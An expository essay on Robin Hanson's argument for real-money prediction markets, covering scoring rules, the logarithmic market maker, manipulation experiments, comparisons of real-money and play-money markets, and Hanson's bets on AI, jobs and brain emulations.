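# Robin Hanson's case for forecasting AI with real-money markets

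## Hanson's argument for betting markets, from 1990 onward

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so anyone can read the price as the event's probability. Traders stake cash on real-money markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. On play-money markets such as Manifold, they stake points that they cannot freely turn into cash. Reputation platforms, the best known of which is Metaculus, have no trading. Users state probabilities, and the site scores them for accuracy and combines their forecasts. All these sites carry questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month.

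Robin Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, has argued since about 1990 that betting markets gather scattered information better than journalism, committees, polls or academic peer review. His argument is about betting markets in general, and the papers that set it out take their examples mostly from science and politics. Applying it to AI is an inference, but a small one, because later events will settle many AI questions.

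### Reading a price as a probability

Hanson explained the basic contract in a 2026 podcast interview, the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*. It pays $10 if, for example, US inflation meets a target, and nothing otherwise. Someone creates it by splitting $10 into two claims that trade separately, one worth $10 if inflation meets the target and the other worth $10 if it misses. If buyers bid $3.20 for the first claim and sellers ask $3.30, the implied chance of meeting the target is 32 to 33 percent. A trader who puts the chance at 40 percent can pay $3.30 for a claim she expects to be worth $4.00 on average, and one who puts it at 20 percent can sell for $3.20 a claim she values at $2.00. Each trade pushes the price toward the trader's own belief. The two traders don't have to find each other, because a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and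 sell, can trade with both. The contract also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it settles.

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities, can revise them at any time, and risk only their track records. The site has long used a logarithmic scoring rule, and its headline forecast has been a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Hanson (2007) defines such a rule in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A forecaster who gave probability r to what actually happened receives a + b ln r, where a and b are constants. Raising a forecast from 50 to 80 percent therefore gains 0.47b if the event happens and loses 0.92b if it doesn't.

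Researchers who compare forecasting methods more often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. As with the logarithmic rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p and reports r, their expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r equals p.

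Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is an easier test to pass. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that Manifold markets priced near 40 percent have resolved "yes" about 40 percent of the time. A forecaster who gives the long-run average for every question can also be calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless. Still, because it shows that prices can match frequencies, calibration is a partial answer to critics such as Recht (2026), who denies in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* that prediction markets produce probabilities "in any reasonable sense". It is harder to show that a particular price is the best available estimate for its question.

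### From idea futures to futarchy

Hanson dates the idea to the autumn of 1988, when he was working with people who wanted to build something like the World Wide Web. They hoped that easy access to criticism would make public debate less foolish. Hanson came to doubt that it would, and turned to betting. In *Idea Futures* (Hanson, 1996), he adds that he later found several earlier publications with similar proposals.

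*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) proposed a market in "idea futures", which are bets on how current scientific controversies will eventually be resolved. Hanson complained that academics are rewarded for telling a good story and pleasing insiders, whether or not they turn out to be right. One of his scenarios concerns Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed for decades. In such a market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1-to-4 odds, asserting at least a 20 percent chance that he would be vindicated. His opponents would have had to accept that estimate or spend money to push the odds down, since ridicule alone would not have changed them.

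In another scenario, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino. It subsidises betting on the answer instead of reading grant proposals and picking researchers. A laboratory sees odds of about 5 percent on a high mass, spends $300,000 on an experiment whose result makes a high mass very unlikely, and bets against it before publishing. When it publishes, the price falls and the laboratory earns $400,000. Hanson limited the scheme to questions on which enough evidence would eventually make one answer stand out, and doubted that the morality of abortion was one of them.

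Hanson (1992), in *Idea futures*, presented the proposal to readers of *Extropy*, a magazine about future technology, and promised that it would help people "predict and understand our future". Scientists eventually tried something close to the original plan. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), researchers talked about the 1990 paper over drinks and went on to run betting markets to predict which psychology findings would fail to replicate.

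Government was less receptive. The Policy Analysis Market, a US Department of Defense project on which Hanson worked, would have taken bets on Middle East affairs, such as Syria's gross domestic product and political instability in Iran (Klarreich, *Best Guess*, 2003). In July 2003 prominent politicians attacked it and the Pentagon hastily dropped it. The press called it a terrorism betting market, but Rasooly and Rozzi point out that traders could not have bet on where or when terrorists would strike. They also quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who feared that manipulation of a market with few participants would create a false sense of security or alarm. Hanson remembers another complaint, that intelligence analysts were the proper authorities and a market should not compete with them. He later studied the coverage and concluded that the better-informed press had favoured the project.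 The blogger at Econlib (2005) had similarly noticed that daily papers scorned it, while publications that took longer to write were more sympathetic.

By then Hanson had moved on from markets about the news to decision markets, whose prices estimate an outcome under each option a decision maker could choose. He wanted such estimates because information is most valuable when it changes a decision. Election betting already provides them. If a candidate has a 40 percent chance of winning the nomination and a 20 percent chance of becoming president, dividing the second figure by the first gives a 50 percent chance of winning if nominated, which is what a party wants to know. For a company, Hanson proposes trading its shares in two separate markets, one for the case that the chief executive stays and one for the case that she leaves. The board compares the two prices, and the exchange cancels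 all trades in the market for the case that does not occur.

Boards tend to dismiss executives after bad news, so the price in the "leaves" market partly reflects that news rather than the effect of the dismissal. Cancelling trades does not fix this problem. Deciding some cases by lot would, but boards would then have to keep or dismiss some executives regardless of their performance.

Futarchy extends the scheme to government. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A policy would pass when market prices implied higher expected welfare with it than without it. Hanson suggests a weighted measure of welfare that starts from gross domestic product and adds things like leisure and the environment. He wants small trials before any country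 adopts futarchy, and says that some cryptocurrency firms now run such trials for decisions about their own budgets and appointments.

### Three claims inside the argument

All of this assumes that market prices are accurate, and Hanson's reasons for thinking so combine three claims that people often run together.

One of Hanson's arguments is that cash stakes discourage idle opinions. In 1990 he wanted academics to "put up or shut up" by backing their assertions with at least token bets. This works only if there is a penalty for being wrong. Losing money is one, but a public record of one's errors may be another, and the 1990 proposal included published statistics on how well each person had done. Hanson's 2007 paper also cites play-money markets that forecast film revenues and scientific progress well. The argument therefore supports keeping score, but whether cash works better than points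 is a separate, empirical question.

Markets differ most from Metaculus in allowing arbitrage, which is trading that profits from inconsistent or mistaken prices and so tends to correct them. If the "yes" claim in the inflation example sells for $3.30 and the "no" claim for $6.50, anyone can buy both for $9.80 and collect $10 whatever happens. Prices that are consistent but mistaken are harder to correct, because the trader takes a risk and ties up money until the contract settles. The market therefore needs traders with capital, and enough liquidity (how much they can trade without moving the price far) for their profits to cover the cost of their research. A Metaculus forecaster who is sure that the median is ten points off can add one more forecast to it, but can't give that forecast more weight by staking money.

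The remaining claim is that open entry lets informed people select themselves as traders. Hanson (1995), in *Could gambling save science?*, observes that most people who play commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year, so the minority who remain set the prices. Self-selection requires that informed people hear of the market, have permission to trade, and find it worth their time. Permission can be an obstacle on AI questions, because the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it, and their trades raise the problem of insider trading.

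The story about losers quitting also leaves a puzzle. If every uninformed trader left, the informed would have no one to win from.

### Wolves, sheep and manipulators

Hanson answers with a model that has two kinds of trader. Wolves trade because they know something. Sheep trade for any other reason, such as saving for retirement, insuring against a loss, or having fun. Wolves gain nothing on average from trading with each other, because their clues cancel, so they go where the sheep are. More sheep mean more profit for wolves, which attracts more wolves and leads them to do more research, so prices become more accurate. Recht asks who would take advice from "degenerate gamblers", but in this model the advice comes from the wolves, and the gamblers' losses pay for it.

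The model implies that attempts to manipulate a market can improve its prices. Suppose a lobby wants to kill a bill and bets heavily that it will fail, hoping that legislators will see the price and give up. In the model, the lobby is a sheep because it is trading for a reason other than information. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had warned that oil and coal money would corrupt markets on climate change. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that such money would make the prices better.

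*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalizes the argument. It adds a manipulator to a standard model in which an informed trader hides among uninformed ones. The manipulator wants the price as close as possible to a target that other traders don't know. In the model, the target's average value has no effect on prices, because other traders adjust for the manipulation they expect. Greater uncertainty about the target can raise accuracy, because unpredictable manipulation makes being informed more profitable.

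Hanson acknowledges that after the fact, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, a manipulator who buys does raise the price. The improvement is an average over all possible manipulators, and it arises because other traders expect them and prepare. A commenter on the post asked how an insider could then ever move the price, since the market cannot tell his trade from a manipulator's. The market cannot distinguish the two in a single case, and Hanson himself said the result was no "absolute guarantee".

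Hanson reads his laboratory work as showing that manipulators fail to hurt accuracy, which is a weaker claim than the theory that they improve it. In an experiment that he, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders had an incentive to distort prices, but the others compensated and accuracy did not suffer. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, which Hanson wrote with Oprea, Porter and others, added onlookers who had to estimate an asset's value from prices alone. The prices helped the onlookers considerably but reflected only part of what the traders knew. When the experimenters gave some traders a stake in what the onlookers believed, those traders did try to mislead them.

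Other laboratory results are less favorable. Porter also co-wrote *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010), which found that single-minded manipulators with plenty of money can destroy a market's ability to inform and can mislead people who rely on it, although the offers still waiting for a taker remained informative. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that managers who thought manipulators might be present made too little use of prices even when there were none. The starting point of much of this literature, a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder on how markets pool information, has also come into doubt. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a larger replication that mostly failed, along with a changed design in which pooling occurred reliably.

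Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether traders in live markets reverse random price changes, and Hanson was among those who commented on their design. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed random bets on Manifold, using a sample of 817 markets that included many on AI. They raised the price by five points in a third of the markets, lowered it by five in another third, and left the rest alone. If other traders had undone these bets, the ten-point gap between the first two groups would have closed. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days.

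Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33 percent of the push in a week, compared with 17 percent for markets with fewer traders. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47 percent, compared with 23 percent for the rest, a borderline statistically significant difference. Rasooly and Rozzi explain the pattern with a model in which cautious traders each correct only part of an error. Traders in the model may also treat the price itself as evidence, and the more they do so, the longer an error in the price lasts.

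The experiment is evidence against the arbitrage claim, at least in small markets, where more than half of a price error based on no information remained after two months. It doesn't refute Hanson's theorem, which concerns manipulators whom other traders expect. The Manifold traders had no reason to expect any, and the experiment measured how long the effect of a manipulation lasted, not whether prices became more or less accurate overall.

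Manifold's use of points instead of money might explain why the gap lasted, but the follow-up makes that less likely. Starting in December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving each price by four percentage points. The gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but was still there after six days. Their average bet was only $15.72, though. Near a price of 50 cents, that buys about 30 shares, so whoever reversed the move could expect to gain roughly 60 cents, too little to attract a skilled trader. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, though nobody has tested it, that a push of the same size would last even longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and would look better informed.

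### Paying for a thin market

A market with little trading has two troubles, which Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls the thin market and irrational participation problems. A trader may find no one to trade with. And if someone does accept the bet, a sensible trader should wonder what the other side knows. Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker that always quotes a price and that loses money, on purpose, to people who improve it. He calls it the logarithmic market scoring rule. Each share pays $1 if its outcome occurs, and the program keeps count of the shares sold on each outcome, q₁, q₂ and so on. It computes

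C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

and charges every trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of all such terms, so prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b. As Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, show, a sponsor who starts with no shares sold can never lose more than b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes.

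In an example not taken from Hanson, a foundation runs a market on whether an AI system will pass a stated test by the end of next year, and sets b at $1,000. Before any shares are sold, C is 1,000 × ln 2, or $693, and "yes" and "no" shares each cost 50 cents. The foundation can lose at most that $693.

Suppose a trader who has studied the matter believes the chance is 80 percent. She buys "yes" shares, which raises the price. It reaches 80 cents when exp(q/1,000) equals 4, which takes 1,386 shares. By then C has risen to 1,000 × ln 5, or $1,609, so she has paid $916, about 66 cents a share. She stops there because any further share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. If the system passes, she collects $1,386 and makes a $470 profit. If it fails, she loses the $916. If 80 percent is right, her expected profit is 0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916, or $193.

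Her $470 and $916 are the 0.47b and 0.92b of the logarithmic score, with b now in dollars. A market of this kind is in effect a scoring rule that people take turns using, with each person paying off the previous one. If one trader moves the price from 50 to 65 percent and another moves it from 65 to 80, they earn $262 and $208 when the answer is "yes", a total of $470 again. The foundation's payment depends on the total improvement, not on how many people contribute to it. If 80 percent is right and a manipulator moves the price back to 50, he loses $193 on average, and the next person who knows better can gain the same amount on average by correcting the price.

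The parameter b therefore sets how much traders can earn from information. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that b should reflect how important the question is. Nobody will spend $5,000 on research to earn an expected $193. With b at $100,000, the same knowledge would earn a trader about $19,300 in expectation, and the foundation could lose at most $69,300. Even then, the trader must lock up her stake until the question resolves, and a cautious trader will stop buying before the price reaches her own estimate. The essay also notes that the sponsor pays for information that everyone else then reads for free.

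Hanson's position in 2026 centres on who should pay for the markets. In the Cato Institute interview, he bases the case for their accuracy on decades of comparisons rather than theory. He says markets are "either about as good or substantially better" than polls, committees and other rivals, provided they are compared on the same question, at the same time and with similar resources. An unfunded market with few visitors does not meet that condition.

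Under Hanson's plan, people who want a question answered would subsidise a market on it, as the imaginary foundation did for the neutrino's mass in the 1990 example. Kalshi and Polymarket instead get most of their income from traders who want fun or insurance, so their topics reflect what those traders want to bet on, especially sport. Hanson does not object to this, because sports bettors help to pay for software and legal precedents that other markets can use later. But he calls the present arrangement "a long way from where I'm hoping to go".

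## Tests of real money against play money and reputation scores, 2004 to 2026

If points work as well as cash, sponsors could avoid gambling laws and much of the expense of running Hanson's markets. In 2003 Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran a play-money site called NewsFutures, challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet that real money makes markets more accurate. Servan-Schreiber recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that they bet a bottle of California wine against a French one.

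### Football and other subjects

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, an Irish exchange that took cash from American bettors. They knew of no earlier direct comparison, and they cite Hanson for the popular view that traders forecast well because they risk their own money. For each of 208 National Football League games in the autumn of 2003, they recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

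TradeSports' favourites won 135 of the games and NewsFutures' favourites won 139. Squaring the published errors gives Brier scores of about 0.219 for real money and 0.218 for play money, a difference easily explained by chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a public forecasting contest against 1,947 people. Wolfers lost his wine bet when the play-money market finished the season sixth and the real-money market eighth.

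NewsFutures did involve a little money, since its richest players could bid their points for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspect that two effects of using real money cancelled out. People have more reason to do research when they bet cash, but cash also gives more weight to the wealthy, who may have inherited their money, whereas players on a play-money site can only get rich by being right repeatedly.

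American football is a poor test of the benefit of research, though, as the researchers point out. Newspapers, broadcasters and large betting markets had already analysed the teams closely, so the traders mostly had to weigh public information. NewsFutures players could have copied the betting odds, although the two sites' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, which suggests they did more than that. Real money might matter more where facts are hard to find, as they are for an unreleased AI model.

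Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) used a sequential test, which weighs the evidence as events accumulate, and concluded that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sport. That fits the 2004 explanation, but it is one result from the early years of online markets, and researchers have added little since. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of play-money markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, still cites the 2004 and 2006 findings when it considers whether its results would hold with real stakes.

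### Polls that beat a market

The best-designed experiment in this literature, reported in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), compares trading with polling. The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team competing in a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community's research arm, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to polls in which they stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Random assignment matters because people who choose to bet on public sites may differ from those who choose to post probabilities.

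Market prices beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the result for over- or underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions. The analysis excluded the "superforecasters", the top two percent, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

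The experiment provides much less evidence about cash. According to *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the project ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores. Servan-Schreiber, who co-wrote the paper, says the project paid participants a few hundred dollars for taking part. Neither arrangement put a trader's own money at risk, so this appears to have been a play-money market. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that trading is the best way to combine opinions, but it does not show whether cash would have helped the traders. It also does not show that every reputation platform will beat a market, because the polls needed teams and careful weighting to win.

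Two later comparisons suggest that market prices don't reflect all the available information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining prices with people's self-reported beliefs was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that superforecasters were more accurate than Polymarket, a real-money market, and that a blend weighted 60 percent to the superforecasters and 40 percent to Polymarket beat both. If the columnist fitted those weights to the same questions, the blend was almost certain to come out ahead. The superforecasters' own win doesn't depend on the weights, but they are a hand-picked elite who won't necessarily take part in an open site.

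### Hypermind and the problem of unmatched questions

Servan-Schreiber now runs Hypermind, another play-money market, and has co-founded a company with an AI-powered forecasting platform, so he has a commercial interest in showing that forecasting doesn't need wagers. He discloses that he has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years. In July 2026 he published *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, which covers 1,141 markets and almost a million trades since 2014. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same number of points, and nobody who runs out is given more. The best traders have shared €72,000 in prizes over the twelve years.

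Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119. Servan-Schreiber compared this with scores from Brier.fyi, an independent site, of 0.165 for 259 Polymarket markets and 0.199 for 183 Kalshi markets. Brier.fyi had selected markets with close counterparts on other sites, but Hypermind's questions were not the same ones, so Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three scores are in the same range.

Even that is hard to establish, because a Brier score depends on how difficult the questions are as well as on how good the forecasts are. His own breakdown by topic shows how much this can matter:

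| Topic | Share of Hypermind's markets | Polymarket's Brier score | Kalshi's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 70% | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Economy | 21% | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Sports | 3% | 0.252 | 0.336 |
| Science, technology and health | 4% | 0.103 | 0.192 |
| Other | 2% | 0.173 | 0.300 |
| Average, site's own mix of topics | | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Average, Hypermind's mix of topics | | 0.155 | 0.151 |

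Kalshi is well behind Polymarket when each is scored on its own mix of topics, but slightly ahead when both are reweighted to match Hypermind's mix, even though the forecasts are the same. Reweighting doesn't correct for differences within a topic. One site may list questions about close elections and another about safe seats, or one may list a question a year ahead and another a week ahead. The science and technology row is the closest thing here to a result for AI, but it rests on roughly 28 Polymarket and 37 Kalshi markets, some of them about health.

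The number of possible answers can distort the scores too. In an election with ten candidates, a forecaster who knows nothing might give each one a 10 percent chance. If each candidate is scored as a separate yes-or-no question, that forecaster gets 0.81 for the winner and 0.01 for each of the nine losers. The average is 0.09, which is better than every average in the table. Servan-Schreiber scored Hypermind's outcomes this way, but 61 percent of its markets had only two outcomes, so the distortion there is smaller.

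### A million forecasts, and what calibration leaves out

Calibration seems to offer a way around the problem, because anyone can check it for one site without comparing that site to a rival. In a study that *PNAS* published in October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University checked the calibration of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and ten years. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports good calibration on all four platforms. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

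Manifold and Metaculus run mainly on points and scores, so good calibration evidently doesn't require cash. But the averages hide consistent errors. According to a Russian-language account, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those of election-related events. This is some reason to adjust a price on an AI milestone downward, although technology is a much wider category than AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports a related error on Kalshi and Polymarket, where political prices are often too close to 50 percent.

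The blogger Nicholas Decker objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) that calibration is the wrong standard, because a market that prices every team in every match at 50 percent is well calibrated but useless. A market that prices one team in each match at 100 percent and is wrong in 1 percent of matches is slightly less well calibrated but much more useful.

Decker splits the Brier score into parts to show the difference. In standard notation, with N forecasts grouped by the probability stated,

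Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

where nₖ forecasts gave probability pₖ, a share oₖ of those events happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened. The sum with pₖ in it measures calibration error. The sum after the minus sign measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and ō(1 − ō) depends only on the questions. The 50 percent market scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The overconfident one scores 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01.

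Something close to Decker's worthless market exists on Kalshi. The Hypermind report puts Kalshi's average calibration error at only 1.6 percentage points over 347,373 markets, but 305,064 of those markets were between 45 and 50 percent at their midpoint. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that a few days after opening, a Manifold market due to resolve in a year carries essentially no information beyond the base rate.

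Gilead's team also found that accuracy across the million forecasts improved as events approached, mostly because forecasters got better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. Decker concludes in favor of markets, which consistently had better Brier scores than the other forecasts he tried, except for sports gambling odds. However, he estimates that putting more money into a market does not change its accuracy in the short run.

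### The 2024 election

The advocates' best evidence compares forecasts of the same races, which avoids the problem of unmatched questions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used trading records supplied by Kalshi to compare markets with poll-based models in the final month of the 2024 US campaign. In the presidential race, Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, better than Nate Silver's model at 0.241 and those of FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*, both at 0.252. Someone who used any of the models to bet one contract a day against Kalshi's price would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar staked.

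The markets' advantage over the models in the presidential race rests on a single outcome. The markets without betting caps put Donald Trump's chances at 57 to 60 percent on average, and the models put them at 50 or 51. A constant forecast of 58 percent gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.176 if he wins and 0.336 if he loses, against 0.25 for an even forecast. If the close election had gone the other way, the models would have scored better. Both exchanges also beat the models in the seven battleground states, but Trump won all of them, so these results add less evidence than seven varied outcomes would. In the nineteen Senate races, which are more varied, Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight nearly tied, with scores of 0.090 and 0.094.

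Kalshi's markets predicted the House races less accurately than FiveThirtyEight did. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the vote, and they drew $236,000 in total, against about $10 million for the Senate races. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better) and did better in 20 of the 24 districts. A trader who bet on its forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar staked. Thin trading is an obvious possible explanation, since the informed traders Hanson relies on would have had little to gain from such small markets. But Crane and Strumpf warn that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from chance.

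Data from Kalshi offer a firmer answer to the complaint that bettors are the wrong sort of people. Kalshi's election traders were unrepresentative, as 86 percent were male and half were under 30. But traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the places where they lived. People who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. This looks a lot like Hanson's model, in which poorly informed "sheep" lose money to better-informed "wolves", who set the price. On PredictIt, a smaller exchange that capped stakes at $850 per contract, positions in 2016 followed party registration more closely.

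That cap offers a rough test of whether larger stakes help, but the result depends on how accuracy is measured. In the 2024 presidential race PredictIt scored 0.219, worse than the uncapped markets and better than the models. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) summarises a study by Clinton and Huang (2025) of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle. They found that 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, even though the site was small and capped. Critics say this measure rewards caution and penalises confident forecasts that turn out to be right. The exchanges also listed different markets, which was also a problem with Hypermind's comparison.

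Markets may look more accurate on elections than on other subjects because so many people follow elections. Crane and Strumpf cite research in which Kalshi's markets on inflation and unemployment did at least as well as a Bloomberg survey of forecasters, which is useful evidence because those figures come out every month. Markets have done worse on disease. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) note that the people who bet on outbreaks typically lack training in epidemiology. A real-money market on a technical subject needs traders who understand the subject, and money alone may not attract them.

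### Cash and points on identical questions

Isolating the effect of cash requires comparing a real-money market and a play-money market on the same questions, with the same resolution criteria, at the same times. Timing matters because a question is easier to forecast if it opens later. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* controlled for timing by counting only the period when both sites had the question open, but neither site is a real-money market.

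Servan-Schreiber compared Hypermind, which does not take cash bets, with two real-money markets, PredictIt and the large British betting exchange Betfair. He used the same four political events of 2016 and 2017 for each: the Brexit vote, Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's victory in France. Hypermind's daily prices were on average 16 percent more accurate than PredictIt's and 17 percent more accurate than Betfair's. However, the comparison covers only four events, and Hypermind's owner picked them.

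An undergraduate planned a larger test and opened a Manifold market about it called *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* The student aimed to collect at least 150 pairs of markets with identical resolution criteria and compare their prices a week before they resolved. Traders on Manifold, who bet points rather than the cash used on Polymarket, at one stage put the chance of a significant win for Polymarket at 44 percent. The student's list of topics included sport, politics, cryptocurrency prices and awards, but not AI.

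## Hanson's bets on AI and the difficulty of distant payoffs, 2014 to 2026

Hanson has bet on AI himself, in private wagers rather than on an exchange. In late 2014, many commentators were predicting that software would soon take large numbers of jobs. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) replied that people had heard such warnings every few decades for centuries, and he offered to bet that this one was wrong.

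Hanson reasoned that if software could do many more jobs, employers would want much more of it and more computer hardware to run it. A boom would therefore raise the share of the US economy devoted to computer and electronics hardware, which had fallen from 2.3 percent in 1997 to 1.56 percent in 2012. He offered 20-to-1 odds that it would not rise above 5 percent by 2025. He also staked $1,200 against $100 from the blogger Chris Hallquist that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40 percent. That share had dropped from 64 to 58 percent in a decade, but Hanson didn't think automation was the main reason.

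Someone who risks $1 to win $20 breaks even when 20p = 1 − p, which makes p 1/21, or 4.8 percent. The same calculation gives a break-even probability for each of his offers:

| Event by 2025 | Latest level Hanson gave | His odds against it | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware above 5% of the US economy | 1.56% | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Labour's share of US income below 40% | 58% | 12 to 1 | 7.7% |
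| Computer science and engineering above 15% of college majors | 7.9% | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |
| More than 200,000 computer science majors | 43,000 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |

A Twitter user took the hardware bet, staking $50 against Hanson's $1,000. Another sceptic then offered odds of 30 to 1, which break even at a probability of 3.2 percent.

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note saying he had won the bet but could not find Hallquist. Labour's share of income was still above half. Under the scheme Hanson proposed in 1990, a bank would have held both stakes and paid him.

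Hanson's win is only weak evidence of good judgement. If the true chance of labour's share falling below 40 percent had been 20 percent, offering 12-to-1 odds would have been a terrible bet, but he would still have won four times in five. The win is even weaker evidence about what AI can do, because the bets concerned economic shares up to 2025, and AI has since advanced very fast. Hanson would have preferred to bet on software demand and on world figures, but he found those statistics hard to get.

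### Language models and brain emulations

Hanson did worse with a bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, as described in Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*. The 360 forecasters on the question gave him a 0.1 percent chance of winning. He almost certainly lost, since OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 alone. The company still lost about $5 billion that year, according to Fortune (2025).

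This loss is compatible with his wins. Revenue of $3.7 billion is about 0.01 percent of a US economy of roughly $29 trillion, so a product can exceed Hanson's forecast many times over without noticeably changing the national shares he bet on in 2014.

Two other bets concern brain emulations, or "ems", programs that copy the workings of a particular human brain. Hanson expects ems to come before other human-level AI. In one bet, he and Joshua Fox wagered at even odds on whether ems or other AI will dominate when non-biological intelligence of at least human level first controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson argued that building a complex adapted system from scratch takes a great deal of work when a working one already exists. Cities, languages and legal codes accumulate detail that nobody wants to redesign, and he thinks the human mind is the same.

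Language models fit part of this reasoning, since they absorb a lot of human detail from text, but they do it without copying any brain. The bet depends on whether the outcome is closer to an emulation of one brain's cell connections or to the general algorithms found in AI journals at the time. Language models are closer to the algorithms, which favours Fox.

Hanson made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting. The bet is on whether ems or other AI contribute more once US labour participation falls below 10 percent. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning on a question Barnett posted, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*.

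### Why a five-year price can be wrong

The Fox bet could run for decades, so the loser will owe whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500-like funds is worth when the bet ends. Exchange contracts usually pay a fixed number of dollars instead, which distorts their prices.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system reaches some milestone within five years, and every trader knows that none will. If cash earns 4 percent a year elsewhere, a "no" share that pays $1 in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵ today, or 82 cents. Nobody gains by paying more than that, so "yes" shares can stay near 18 cents even though they are worthless.

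The same problem arises when the event is possible. If its true chance is 10 percent, a "yes" share is worth 8 cents today and a "no" share 74 cents. At any "yes" price between 8 and 26 cents, neither share is worth buying. The range is always 18 cents wide, because a pair of shares costs $1 and is worth 82 cents. A "yes" price of 20 cents is therefore consistent with traders all putting the chance at 3 percent or all putting it at 24 percent.

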